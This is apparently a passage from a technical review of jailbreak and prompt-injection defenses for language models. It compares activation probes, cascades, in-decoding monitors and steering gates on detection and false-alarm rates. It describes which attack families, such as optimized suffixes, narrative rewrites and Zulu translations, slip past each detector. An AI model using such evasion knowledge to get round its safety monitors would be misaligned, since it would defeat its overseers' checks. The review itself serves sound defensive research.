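Their main difficulty was long prompts, which dilute an averaged score. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 20-token request contributes about one part in 45,000. The team's preferred design therefore looks for the most suspicious short passage. A small neural network processes each token's hidden state, and each of ten attention heads gives the token a harm value vⱼ and an importance aⱼ. For every window of ten tokens ending at token t, the head computes

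v̄ₜ = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

and keeps the highest v̄ₜ in the prompt. The probe adds up the results from the ten heads.

On attacks hidden among whole code repositories, a linear probe with a plain average missed 99% and a standard attention probe missed 88%. The new design missed 3%, although none of its roughly 3,200 training prompts were long. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked but raised the training cost 22-fold. Probes that took only the highest-scoring token for each head were less reliable. One missed almost no long attacks but flagged 82% of long benign prompts.

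Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. They set the probe threshold by minimizing a weighted error that counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. The prompted models gave only a verdict, so the two methods balance false alarms against missed attacks differently. A second run, which counted a false alarm 50 times as much, brought the probes' false alarm rate on ordinary prompts close to that of the prompted models.

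| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Benign security questions flagged | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as narratives missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, main setting | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Probe, stricter on false alarms | 0.2% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 7.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

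With the stricter setting, the probe was about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain attacks, slightly better on known jailbreaks, and much worse on attacks that Gemini had rewritten as narratives. It raised fewer false alarms on benign security questions. The overall ranking depends on how much a missed attack counts. Flash had a lower total error than the probe under the main weighting (2.0% against 2.6%) but a higher one under the other (1.3% against 0.9%).

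The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted Gemini model. As with Anthropic's system, the best results came from combining the two in a cascade. Prompts with low probe scores are let through, those with high scores are treated as attacks, and those in between go to Gemini. A cascade with Gemini Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best systems is uncertain.

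Kramár and colleagues warn that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They also cite work by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against encoded requests better than language-model classifiers did, so which defense works better may depend heavily on the type of attack.

The findings informed probes that Google has put into user-facing versions of Gemini. In the main test, the ordinary prompts were all about coding, and 0.7% of them were flagged. That is the closest figure to a refusal rate on real traffic, but it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, which covers final decisions on live traffic after a check by a second classifier.

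### What happens when the probe fires

In Anthropic's system, a flag from the probe only escalates the exchange for a further check. If the combined score is then too high, the system refuses. It keeps checking while the model writes, so it can also block the rest of an answer partway through. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a similar sequence, but its first stage detects a sensitive topic, such as biology, rather than a jailbreak.

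Kramár and colleagues say that, for Gemini, a score above the threshold can trigger "a misuse mitigation" in place of the normal answer. They don't specify whether the production system blocks the request, logs it or does something else.

Neither paper reports refusal steering as the deployed response. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as future work, feeding the classifier's signals directly into the model's word selection. AISA already does something similar by using a risk score to adjust the model's logits.

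## Do the triggers recognize kinds of attack they were not trained on?

Triggers detect some kinds of attack they were not trained on and miss others almost completely. In the most demanding test, linear probes trained on plain harmful requests caught 40% to 71% of jailbreaks with thresholds meant to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts. With thresholds meant to flag 1%, they caught 19% to 42%. Reported results for some other defenses are much better, partly because the tests were easier and partly because the results include refusals that the model would have given without the defense.

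### What a fair test needs

A fair test leaves whole attack families out of training. If the test set is instead a random tenth of all the jailbreaks, its prompts use the same templates as the training prompts, and the probe can score well just by recognizing those templates.

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters by training AlphaSteer for Mistral 7B on one attack family, then adding others. The table gives StrongReject scores as percentages, where lower is safer. GCG adds an optimized suffix to the prompt. In PAIR and TAP, another language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies.

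| Families in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

An attack family's score changed little until that family was added to the training data, and then it fell sharply. Testing only on families in the training data would not have revealed this problem.

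The benign test prompts should also have the same format as the attacks, since Bosco and Srinivasan's plain detector fired on most benign prompts in jailbreak templates. Finally, the builder has to set the threshold before the test, using benign prompts like those the system will receive, because choosing it afterward makes a probe look better than it is.

### Twelve unfamiliar families

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internals, running each on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They trained one, a linear probe, on 800 benign prompts and 800 plain harmful ones. HiddenDetect also reads hidden states, GradSafe uses gradients, and MTK compares a prompt's hidden states with those of stored examples.

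The probe was not trained on any of the twelve attack families, which include optimized suffixes, translation into Zulu, requests split into pieces, jailbreaks collected from the internet and persuasive rewordings.

The team set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts to a chatbot, the linear probe then flagged 12% to 20% of benign prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, it flagged 15% to 26%. Even with a sample as small as 200 prompts, chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%.

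Part of the gap probably arose because the probe's benign training data included other prompts from Dolly. The probe therefore gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for real users. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still not exactly.

Tehabsim and colleagues then set new thresholds on about 1,000 benign ToxicChat prompts and checked them on 500 others. The table shows the linear probe's results. The last column covers SAA, a family that places a request in a fixed template and adds an optimized suffix, and the other columns are averages over the twelve families.

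| Model | AUROC | Caught, 5% threshold from Dolly | Caught, 5% threshold from ToxicChat | Caught, 1% threshold from ToxicChat | SAA caught, 5% threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% | 46.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% | 0.0% |

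Much of the detection at the Dolly threshold therefore came from flagging too many prompts. At the 1% threshold, the probe caught no SAA prompts on any model.

On Llama 3, the probe's AUROC for SAA was 0.59, so it could hardly tell those attacks from benign prompts. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, the AUROC was 0.88, but the probe caught almost none of the attacks. This can happen if, for example, every attack scores higher than 88% of benign prompts and lower than the other 12%. The AUROC is then 0.88, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of benign prompts catches none of the attacks.

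All the original SAA prompts contain the same harmful request, so they are nearly a single test case. For a more thorough test of MTK, the team built a version of SAA with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11% of them on Llama 2 and under 1% on Llama 3. It caught 94% and 97% of the same requests without the suffix, so the suffix had hidden them. But on Llama 3, MTK caught 95% of attacks from nanoGCG, another suffix family. MTK's detection rate on one kind of optimized suffix is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

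A much simpler filter, which uses a language model to measure how improbable short stretches of the prompt are, did better on SAA. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models. It caught only 9% to 17% of attacks on average, because many jailbreaks are written in fluent language, but it could catch attacks that a probe misses.

Each of the other three detectors also had weak spots. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one sizable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% threshold. Without SAA, nine combinations still had such a family, and in eight of them that family was the Zulu translations. This fits Aziz and colleagues' finding that harmful prompts in low-resource languages give a weaker signal.

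The averages are rough because all twelve families count equally, even though the three that contain persuasive prompts have only 19, 37 and 44 examples and most of the others have 500. The study measures whether the detector flags a prompt, not whether the model would have answered it. All the attacks are fixed, and an attacker who can adapt to a probe will probably get more attacks past it.

### False alarms in daily traffic

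How much these error rates matter depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. The table applies the linear probe's measured rates on Llama 2 to this example. The probe's false-positive rate on ToxicChat was 19.8% with the Dolly threshold, 4.0% with the recalibrated 5% threshold, and 1.2% with the recalibrated 1% threshold.

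| Threshold | False alarms | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, from Dolly | 197,800 | 954 | 46 | 207 |
| 5%, from ToxicChat | 40,000 | 705 | 295 | 57 |
| 1%, from ToxicChat | 12,000 | 363 | 637 | 33 |

Even at the strictest threshold, about 97% of the alarms are false, and the probe misses nearly two-thirds of the attacks. If all the attackers switched to SAA, the middle threshold would catch about two attacks a day instead of 705.

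A system that steers or refuses on every alarm would affect 12,000 to nearly 200,000 harmless prompts a day. A cascade like Anthropic's can use a lower threshold, but its second classifier can't catch an attack the probe misses.

The ratio of caught attacks to false alarms also depends on the attack rate, which is invented here. If 50,000 of the million prompts were jailbreaks, the middle threshold would catch about 35,000 attacks and raise about 38,000 false alarms. A builder therefore needs to estimate the attack rate as well as measure the false-positive rate.

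### When new examples reduce detection

A natural remedy is to add examples of the attacks that a detector misses. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK, which stores 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, MTK ranks the stored prompts by their distance from the new one and computes the average rank of the k nearest benign prompts:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k)·Σ mⱼ

Here mⱼ is the number of harmful prompts that are closer than the j-th nearest benign one. Suppose k = 3 and the nearest stored prompts are, in order, benign, harmful, benign, harmful, harmful and benign. The values of mⱼ are then 0, 1 and 3, so r = 2 + 4/3 ≈ 3.3. If the three nearest prompts were all benign, r would be 2. MTK flags a prompt if its values of r across the layers are unusual for a benign prompt.

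The team replaced 200 of the stored harmful prompts with SAA-style ones that were not in the test set, refitted the detector, and reset the threshold to 5%. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. The table shows detection rates with the control set and then with the SAA-style set.

| Model | SAA caught | Other eleven families caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% → 70.6% | 55.5% → 56.4% |
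| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% → 100% | 78.9% → 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% → 32.4% | 41.7% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.9% → 100% | 55.9% → 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new examples closed the gap in SAA detection but lowered detection of the other families by six or seven percentage points. On Mistral, detection of the other families collapsed and SAA detection didn't improve.

Such losses can occur because every MTK score depends on the whole stored set. In the example above, replacing two of the three nearby harmful prompts with distant SAA-style ones would lower r from 3.3 to 2.7 or less, so the attack would look more benign. The swap also changes the benign prompts' scores, which determine the threshold. If the threshold rises, attacks that scored just above the old threshold may no longer set off an alarm.

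In Chen and colleagues' test of AlphaSteer, scores on the earlier attack families stayed about the same as new ones joined the training data. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary linear probe would behave the same way. A linear probe uses a single set of weights for all families, so fitting it to a new family could plausibly weaken its response to another. It makes sense to recheck every family after adding examples, whatever the detector.

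### Matched twins

A detector can also fail on unfamiliar attacks because it learned a shortcut, meaning a feature that happens to separate the training examples. The clearest test of this comes from a related problem, indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page, and an AI agent that reads the text follows them instead of its user's request.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tests linear probes on six open models acting as agents in a simulated bank, office workspace, Slack account and travel service. In the standard training data, the positive examples are hidden states from just after the agent has read an injection, and the negative examples come from other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much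 text the agent has just read.

Those differences are almost enough to pass the usual test. A classifier that used only seven numbers describing position and text length, not the words or hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

To remove the shortcuts, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with closely matched harmless cases. One was a clean twin, which is the same point in the task without the injection. Another was a look-alike, which is a harmless notice formatted like the attack. They also inserted harmless instructions meant for people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

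They then trained the same kind of classifier with and without twins and look-alikes in its data. The matched version's data included both, along with other moments from clean runs and some attacks without their formatting ("plain-text attacks" in the table). The figures are medians over the six models at a threshold of 0.5.

| Test case | Flagged in familiar applications, standard → matched data | Flagged in new applications, standard → matched data |
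|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% → 17% | 39% → 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 95% → 11% | 81% → 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 81% → 33% | 58% → 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 97% → 96% | 89% → 58% |

In applications the probe was trained on, matched data removed most false alarms and barely affected detection. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probe missed many more plain-text attacks. Removing a shortcut therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe will recognize attacks in a new setting.

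The fix also carried over only partly to other attack templates. The training look-alikes all used one template. In familiar applications, the matched probe still flagged 49% of harmless notices placed in two other templates, compared with 92% for the version trained on standard data.

False alarms add a lot of work even when a second check makes the final decision. If 1% of the items an agent reads contain an attack, a probe built with the standard recipe would send 315,000 of every million items to the second check at the 0.5 threshold. The matched probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, that is about 88 hours of checking for the standard probe and 21 for the matched one.

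A stricter threshold hides much of the shortcut's effect. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of a new application's normal traffic, the standard probe caught a median of 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the matched probe caught 74%. Most clean twins scored below that threshold. Matched data and a threshold set on real traffic therefore partly solve the same problem, and using both isn't always better than using the threshold alone.

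The experiment's method also applies to jailbreak probes, but its numbers don't, because it used injected instructions rather than harmful requests. The benign requests that Bosco and Srinivasan wrapped in jailbreak templates are look-alikes of this kind.

### A defense trained on plain requests

AttentionSwitch has much better results on attacks that were missing from its training data. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, change the outputs of attention heads instead of adding a steering vector. Training selects 20% of the model's heads and learns how strongly to scale each one. For a head with output o and query vector q, the defense uses

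o' = a·o, where a = exp(λ·tanh(q·w/√d + b))

The defense first rescales q to a standard size. Training sets the weights w and the bias b, and d is the number of components in q. Because λ = ln 5, the factor a lies between 1/5 and 5. It can change with every token of the prompt, and the defense stops scaling once the answer begins. The defense has no threshold or separate probe, so it resembles graded steering more than a binary gate.

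In one experiment, the only harmful training examples were 15 plain requests, paired with the model's own refusals. The training set also included 15 benign prompts, paired with the model's normal answers. The team then tested five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the average share of harmful prompts that the five models rejected.

| Test prompts | No defense | AttentionSwitch |
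|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 90.4% | 99.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57.2% | 94.4% |
| Six attacks with optimized tokens | 74.1% | 96.7% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% |
| All nine types | 71.2% | 96.4% |

Refusals of safe XSTest questions rose from 8.6% to 10.3%, and the models still answered 98.5% of everyday Alpaca prompts helpfully. Training on a single type of jailbreak also worked. Average rejection was 98.3% when the only harmful training examples were 15 human-written jailbreaks, and 97.2% when they were 15 GCG prompts. AttentionSwitch didn't show a trade-off between families like MTK's.

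These are strong results, with two reservations. Six of the nine test types are optimized tokens, so the set is less varied than Tehabsim and colleagues' twelve families. The team also chose the training settings, such as the learning rate, using a validation set that included human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. Those two attacks therefore partly informed the defense's design, although the defense trained only on plain requests and the model weights stayed fixed.

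### A detector of framing

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) presents FrameShield, which looks for the way an attacker presents a request. The team separates a prompt's goal, such as cheating in an online exam, from its framing, such as advice for a film script. They used GPT-4.1 to combine goals with different framings and produce most of their 6,269 prompts. In one benign example, a film consultant explains how a character protects creative work from piracy.

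A small neural network learns to split each hidden state into a goal vector and a framing vector. It is trained to produce similar framing vectors for prompts with the same framing but different goals, and similar goal vectors for prompts with the same goal but different framings.

FrameShield then calculates the average and spread of the framing vectors of about 1,200 benign prompts. It rescales each new framing vector so that benign prompts vary equally in every direction, discards the directions that originally accounted for 80% of the variation, and measures the squared length of what remains. It flags a prompt if that squared length exceeds the 95th percentile expected for benign framings, so the false-positive rate should be about 5%.

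Farzam and colleagues tested whether FrameShield works on categories of goal, such as fraud or misinformation, that it was not trained on. The version that chooses its layer using harmful and benign examples averaged 81% accuracy over eight models on categories it was trained on and 74% on new ones. The version that always reads the last layer stayed at 72% to 73% on both.

This test holds out the request, which is the part of the prompt FrameShield is meant to ignore. FrameShield should therefore easily catch a new request in a familiar framing, such as a film script. A new framing would be harder to catch, but the experiment doesn't test this because it leaves no framings out of training.

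The accuracy figures are also difficult to compare because the mix of prompts seems to change. Let TP be the share of all test prompts that are correctly flagged attacks. From the definition of F1,

TP = F1·(1 − accuracy) / (2·(1 − F1))

On attack categories it was not trained on, the last-layer version for Llama 2 had an accuracy of 0.69 and an F1 score of 0.81. These scores imply that about 66% of all test prompts were attacks that it correctly flagged. At least that share of the prompts must have been attacks, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have scored about as well.

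On familiar categories, the same version had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 score of 0.70. If half of those prompts were benign, it flagged about 80% of the benign ones, far above the intended 5%. Other models did better, but a threshold based on the expected spread of benign framings needs checking against actual prompts.

### Why the results differ

The three jailbreak studies measure different things under the same broad heading of generalization.

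| | Linear probe | AttentionSwitch | FrameShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| New in the test | All twelve attack families | Eight of nine types of prompt | Categories of goal |
| Benign test prompts | Real users' prompts | Alpaca and XSTest | Written and generated prompts, some with jailbreak-like framings |
| Threshold | 1% or 5% on separate user prompts | None | 95th percentile of benign framings |
| Score | Prompts flagged | Final refusals | Accuracy and F1 |

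The scoring probably explains a large part of the gap between the linear probe and AttentionSwitch. A final refusal can come from the defense or from the model's own training. If a detector catches a share d of attacks and the model refuses a share q without help, and the two are independent, the system rejects

1 − (1 − d)(1 − q)

q was 71.2% for AttentionSwitch's undefended models. A probe that caught and blocked 40% to 71% of attacks would raise total rejection to between 83% and 92%, which is much closer to AttentionSwitch's 96.4% than the detection rates are. This estimate is too high if the probe tends to miss the same attacks that the model answers, which is likely when a jailbreak suppresses signals that both rely on.

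AttentionSwitch still cut the share of harmful prompts that the models didn't reject from 28.8% to 3.6%, so the models' own refusals don't explain its success. Its effect on benign traffic is less certain, because Alpaca prompts are simple and XSTest's safe questions don't come in jailbreak templates. The linear probe's false-positive rate more than doubled on all four models when Tehabsim and colleagues switched from curated instructions to real users' prompts, and AttentionSwitch hasn't been tested on such prompts.

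To compare the two defenses directly, researchers would test both on the same models and attack families, and on real users' prompts and wrapped benign requests. They would then report how often the model finally refuses under each defense when both have the same rate of needless refusals.

### Training on simulated jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues try to avoid needing examples of every attack family by simulating the hidden states that jailbreaks produce. They start with hidden states from plain harmful requests that the model refuses, then search for directions that cause a large and consistent change at a later layer when added at an early one.

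For a direction v, let Δh(v) be the change at the later layer and let u be a direction that describes the expected change. With the v's and u's as the columns of matrices V and U, the search maximizes the average of

u·Δh(v)

minus a penalty, λ·(‖UᵀU − I‖² + ‖VᵀV − I‖²), that grows as the directions within each set become more alike. The search uses no jailbreak prompts. It looks only for strong and varied effects, and some of those turn out to be compliance. When the team asked a model which cars are easy to steal and how to steal them, one direction made it begin listing the cars, another made it add that the instructions were for educational purposes, and a third left it refusing.

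In Llama 3 8B, an average of 62 out of 128 directions produced a harmful answer to a given request. The figures were 94 for Mistral 7B and 75 for Qwen2.5 7B. Each simulated jailbreak is

h_sim = h_refuse + R·v

where R is a fixed distance.

The defense is a small neural network f that assigns a number to every hidden state, with higher numbers for states that lead to refusal. At run time, it moves the state uphill in several small steps:

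h ← h + η·∇f(h)

Here η is the step size and ∇f(h) is the gradient of f, which points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Training makes the gradient large around simulated jailbreaks and close to zero around benign prompts. The gradient therefore determines whether to steer, in which direction and how far, without a separate probe.

Training alternates between an attack step and a defense step. The attack step searches for directions that lead to states where the slope is still too flat to correct them, and the defense step retrains f on those states. As training went on, the simulated states covered more of the space that real jailbreaks occupy.

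Chen and colleagues tested three models against six jailbreak families that the defense had not been trained on, and report attack success rates mostly below 5%. If this result holds in other settings, developers could prepare for unfamiliar attacks without first collecting examples of them.

The method still depends on its benign examples, because training flattens the slope only around the benign hidden states it includes. A harmless request in a jailbreak template, such as one that asks a fictional thief for a bread recipe, may lie close to the simulated attacks. The defense could then push the model to refuse it.

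## Should the defense act on the prompt or during the answer?

A defense should probably check both the prompt and the answer as the model writes it. Checking the prompt takes little compute and can stop a harmful answer before it starts, while checking the answer can catch jailbreaks whose prompts look harmless. But monitoring an answer slows the model, creates more chances for false alarms, and often takes a few dozen tokens to detect harm. None of the studies described here compares these timings with the same probe and false-positive rate, so the evidence is incomplete.

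### Three timings

| Timing | What the trigger can read | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on the prompt | The request and its framing | Almost nothing for a probe | Misses harm that becomes clear only in the answer |
| On the first answer tokens | The prompt and the start of the reply | A delay of a few tokens | Misses answers that start harmlessly, and may mistake an eager opening for a harmful one |
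| Throughout the answer | Everything written so far | Extra work at many tokens | Detects some harm late and has many chances to raise a false alarm |

In the retired thief example, a prompt probe has to judge the request for a story. The first answer tokens may describe only the thief's workshop, and the instructions for stealing a car may not appear until several paragraphs later.

A prefilled opening to the answer can affect a probe on the last token before the model starts writing, because that token is part of the opening. Like a suffix, the opening can't affect a probe on the last token of the user's request.

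Frequent checks also raise the false-positive rate. If each check on a harmless answer has a probability f of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent, then the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, and the checks are independent, 80 checks would flag 7.7% of harmless answers at least once. The true rate would be lower because neighboring checks read nearly the same text. Still, a builder should set the threshold using the highest score in each of many harmless answers, rather than the scores of individual tokens.

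### Testing the answer with a disclaimer

A jailbroken model sometimes gives harmful instructions and then warns that they are illegal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, use this tendency to detect harm while the model is still writing. At a random 20% of tokens, their defense, SafeProbing, adds "Note that this is" to a copy of the unfinished answer. It then measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical":

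L = −(1/n)·Σ ln P(dᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in "illegal and unethical", and P(dᵢ) is the probability of the i-th token given all the text before it. A low L means the model assigns the phrase a high probability. If L falls below 2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token, the system stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. SafeProbing therefore uses the model's output probabilities instead of a linear probe on its hidden states.

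A version of the model fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples does the checking. The original model writes the answer, so the defense doesn't change an answer that passes every check.

In one example, the model wrote a guide to identity theft. L was 4.37 after the introduction, between 0.07 and 0.23 during the instructions, and 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting people's identities. A single check at the beginning or the end would have let the whole guide through.

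The table compares attack success by when the checks took place, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of jailbreak strategies, ReNeLLM hides the request in a task such as completing a table, and DRA disguises the request's words for the model to reassemble.

| Model | Attack | No defense | One check at the end | Checks at 5% of tokens | Checks at 20% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
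| Qwen2.5 7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 73.3% | 71.2% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| | ReNeLLM | 79.6% | 66.9% | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| | DRA | 94.4% | 38.5% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 84.8% | 13.1% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| | ReNeLLM | 99.2% | 24.4% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| | DRA | 84.4% | 9.0% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

This is good evidence that checking during the answer works better than checking afterward, because both use the same detector and threshold. But the comparison somewhat favors frequent checks, which also raise more false alarms. The team doesn't report how often the single check refused harmless prompts. With a looser threshold, that check might have been more effective while needlessly refusing no more often than the frequent checks.

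Across seven kinds of jailbreak, SafeProbing lowered average attack success from 69.0% to 4.9% in Qwen2.5 and from 87.7% to 1.8% in Mistral. With the defense, Qwen2.5 refused 18 of XSTest's 250 safe questions and Mistral refused 11, while accuracy on GSM8K's math problems didn't change. Responses took 1.48 times as long with checks at 20% of tokens and 1.12 times as long with checks at 5%, so the lower rate seems the better choice.

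SafeProbing was weaker on some other models. On a different set of harmful requests, DRA still succeeded 25% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 39% of the time against GLM-4 9B.

### TrajGuard

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, monitor hidden states directly. They computed the average and spread of the hidden states for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions at eight layers. As the model writes each token, TrajGuard measures how far the hidden state is from each average, adjusting for the group's spread, and calculates

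r = d_benign − d_harmful

The value of r rises as the answer moves away from the harmless group and toward the harmful one. A single unusual token can also raise it, so TrajGuard averages r over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. It uses the result, r̄ₜ, to update a running score:

pₜ = 0.8·pₜ₋₁ + 0.2·r̄ₜ

The alarm goes off when p stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row. Suppose the threshold is 4 and r̄ jumps from 0 to 10. The next five values of p are 2, 3.6, 4.9, 5.9 and 6.7, so p crosses the threshold at the third token and the alarm goes off at the fifth.

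When that happens, TrajGuard pauses the answer and asks the same model, with separate instructions, whether the unfinished text is safe. If the verdict is "unsafe," TrajGuard ends the answer. If it is "safe," TrajGuard resets p to zero and the model continues. Without the reset, the accumulated score could trigger another check almost immediately.

The table shows average attack success for 12 kinds of jailbreak, based on 100 HarmBench requests. Qwen3Guard, a guard model, checked only the prompt.

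| Model | No defense | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

TrajGuard did better on three of the four models, but timing may not be the only reason, since the two systems also use different detectors. The test also used a strict standard, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4o scored the answer 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. It limited answers to 128 tokens, so it could miss harm that appears later.

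For most attacks, TrajGuard raised the alarm after 18 to 33 tokens on average, but for DeepInception, which places the request inside layers of fiction, it took about 86. A check on only the first few tokens would probably have missed many of these attacks, although TrajGuard's smoothing accounts for some of the delay. If a service displays text as the model writes it, the user will already have seen everything written before the alarm.

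Liu and colleagues argue that monitoring is especially useful against encoded requests, because the model has to work out the harmful meaning to answer. But TrajGuard lowered the average success rate of cipher attacks only from 29% to 14%, partly because its second check let some of them through. When the team replaced that check with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on similar attacks, DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna fell from 16% to zero, and the cipher's from 13% to 7%. Only the second check had changed, so the hidden-state alarm must have already flagged the attacks that the new version stopped.

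The second check also prevents many needless refusals. On Vicuna, the full system raised the false-positive rate on XSTest by 1.5 percentage points, while in a separate test on harmless prompts, the alarm alone raised it by 18.4 points. The alarm went off an average of 0.47 times per XSTest prompt and 0.06 times per Alpaca prompt. The team set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores from harmless answers. If those were the scores of individual tokens, that would help explain why so many complete answers set off the alarm.

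The number of tokens that must exceed the threshold to trigger an alarm also matters. On Vicuna, requiring only one token lowered attack success from 5% to 2%, but raised the increase in false positives from 1.5 to 8.9 points. Requiring five tokens reduced that increase to 0.8 points but let 10% of attacks succeed.

TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token on harmless prompts, compared with 38.5 for Llama Guard 3. Running its second check every 40 tokens, without any hidden-state alarm, left false positives unchanged but raised the delay per answer from 190 to 750 milliseconds. The clearest benefit of reading hidden states is therefore fewer slow checks. The paper doesn't report attack success for the version without the alarm, so it is unclear whether hidden states also help catch more attacks.

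### DeepAlign

TrajGuard relies on harm becoming easier to detect as the answer develops. But in *Bleeding Pathways*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the hidden states of harmful and safe answers become harder to tell apart as the model writes. They argue that this forces the model to decide early whether to comply. It may then refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous and miss harmful ones hidden in innocent-looking tasks.

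The two findings may be compatible. Liu and colleagues studied the early part of the answer and chose layers where jailbreaks were easy to distinguish, while *Bleeding Pathways* focuses on the last layer block and describes the problem as worse in longer harmful answers. Harm could become easy to detect in the first few dozen tokens and then harder to detect. That would be another reason to check throughout the answer rather than only at the end.

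DeepAlign is a defense that fine-tunes the model with a loss computed partly on hidden states. Its contrastive steering, applied at the midpoint of the answer, pushes the hidden states of harmful and harmless text further apart. The trained model is meant to recognize harm partway through an answer and change course by itself, without a probe or gate. This should add no delay, but a builder has to change the model's weights and can't switch the defense off for a prompt that looks harmless.

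Zhang and colleagues report that DeepAlign reduced the success of nine kinds of jailbreak to near-zero or minimal levels. Wrongful refusals of difficult harmless requests fell by up to 3.5%, and performance on standard tasks fell by less than 1%. These results support training a model to respond to harm in the middle of an answer, but they don't show how well a gate would work at that point.

### Why a gate needs hysteresis

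A gate that steers during the answer changes the text it reads next. A refusal such as "I can't help you steal a car" still mentions stealing a car, so the gate may stay open and keep adding the refusal vector. This could damage the text, since constant steering made most of Falcon-Mamba's longer answers incoherent. The gate could also open and close repeatedly if steering lowers the harm score enough to close it and the model then returns to the harmful answer, raising the score again.

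Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, limit the flickering with hysteresis, which means using a higher threshold for turning steering on than for turning it off. Their defense, GSAE, has two gates. The first gives the prompt a risk score:

- At 0.65 or above, the system returns a fixed refusal.
- Below 0.30, the model answers without steering or monitoring.
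- In between, the model begins its answer and the second gate monitors it.

The second gate scores each new token with the same classifier. It turns steering on after two consecutive scores above 0.9 and off after three consecutive scores below 0.7.

Suppose the scores for eight tokens are 0.92, 0.95, 0.78, 0.91, 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.58. A gate with a single threshold of 0.8 would turn on, off, on and off within the first five tokens. GSAE's gate turns on at the second token and stays on until the eighth.

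Hysteresis doesn't stop a gate from staying open too long. When GSAE steered harmful prompts toward refusal, a separate harm probe kept 87% of its original signal. If the gate's classifier behaves similarly, the gate may keep steering after the model has begun to refuse. But removing the harm signal would be worse. Moving hidden states toward the average for safe prompts left the probe with only 31% of its signal, and the refusal rate was 57.5%, compared with 95.8% for GSAE.

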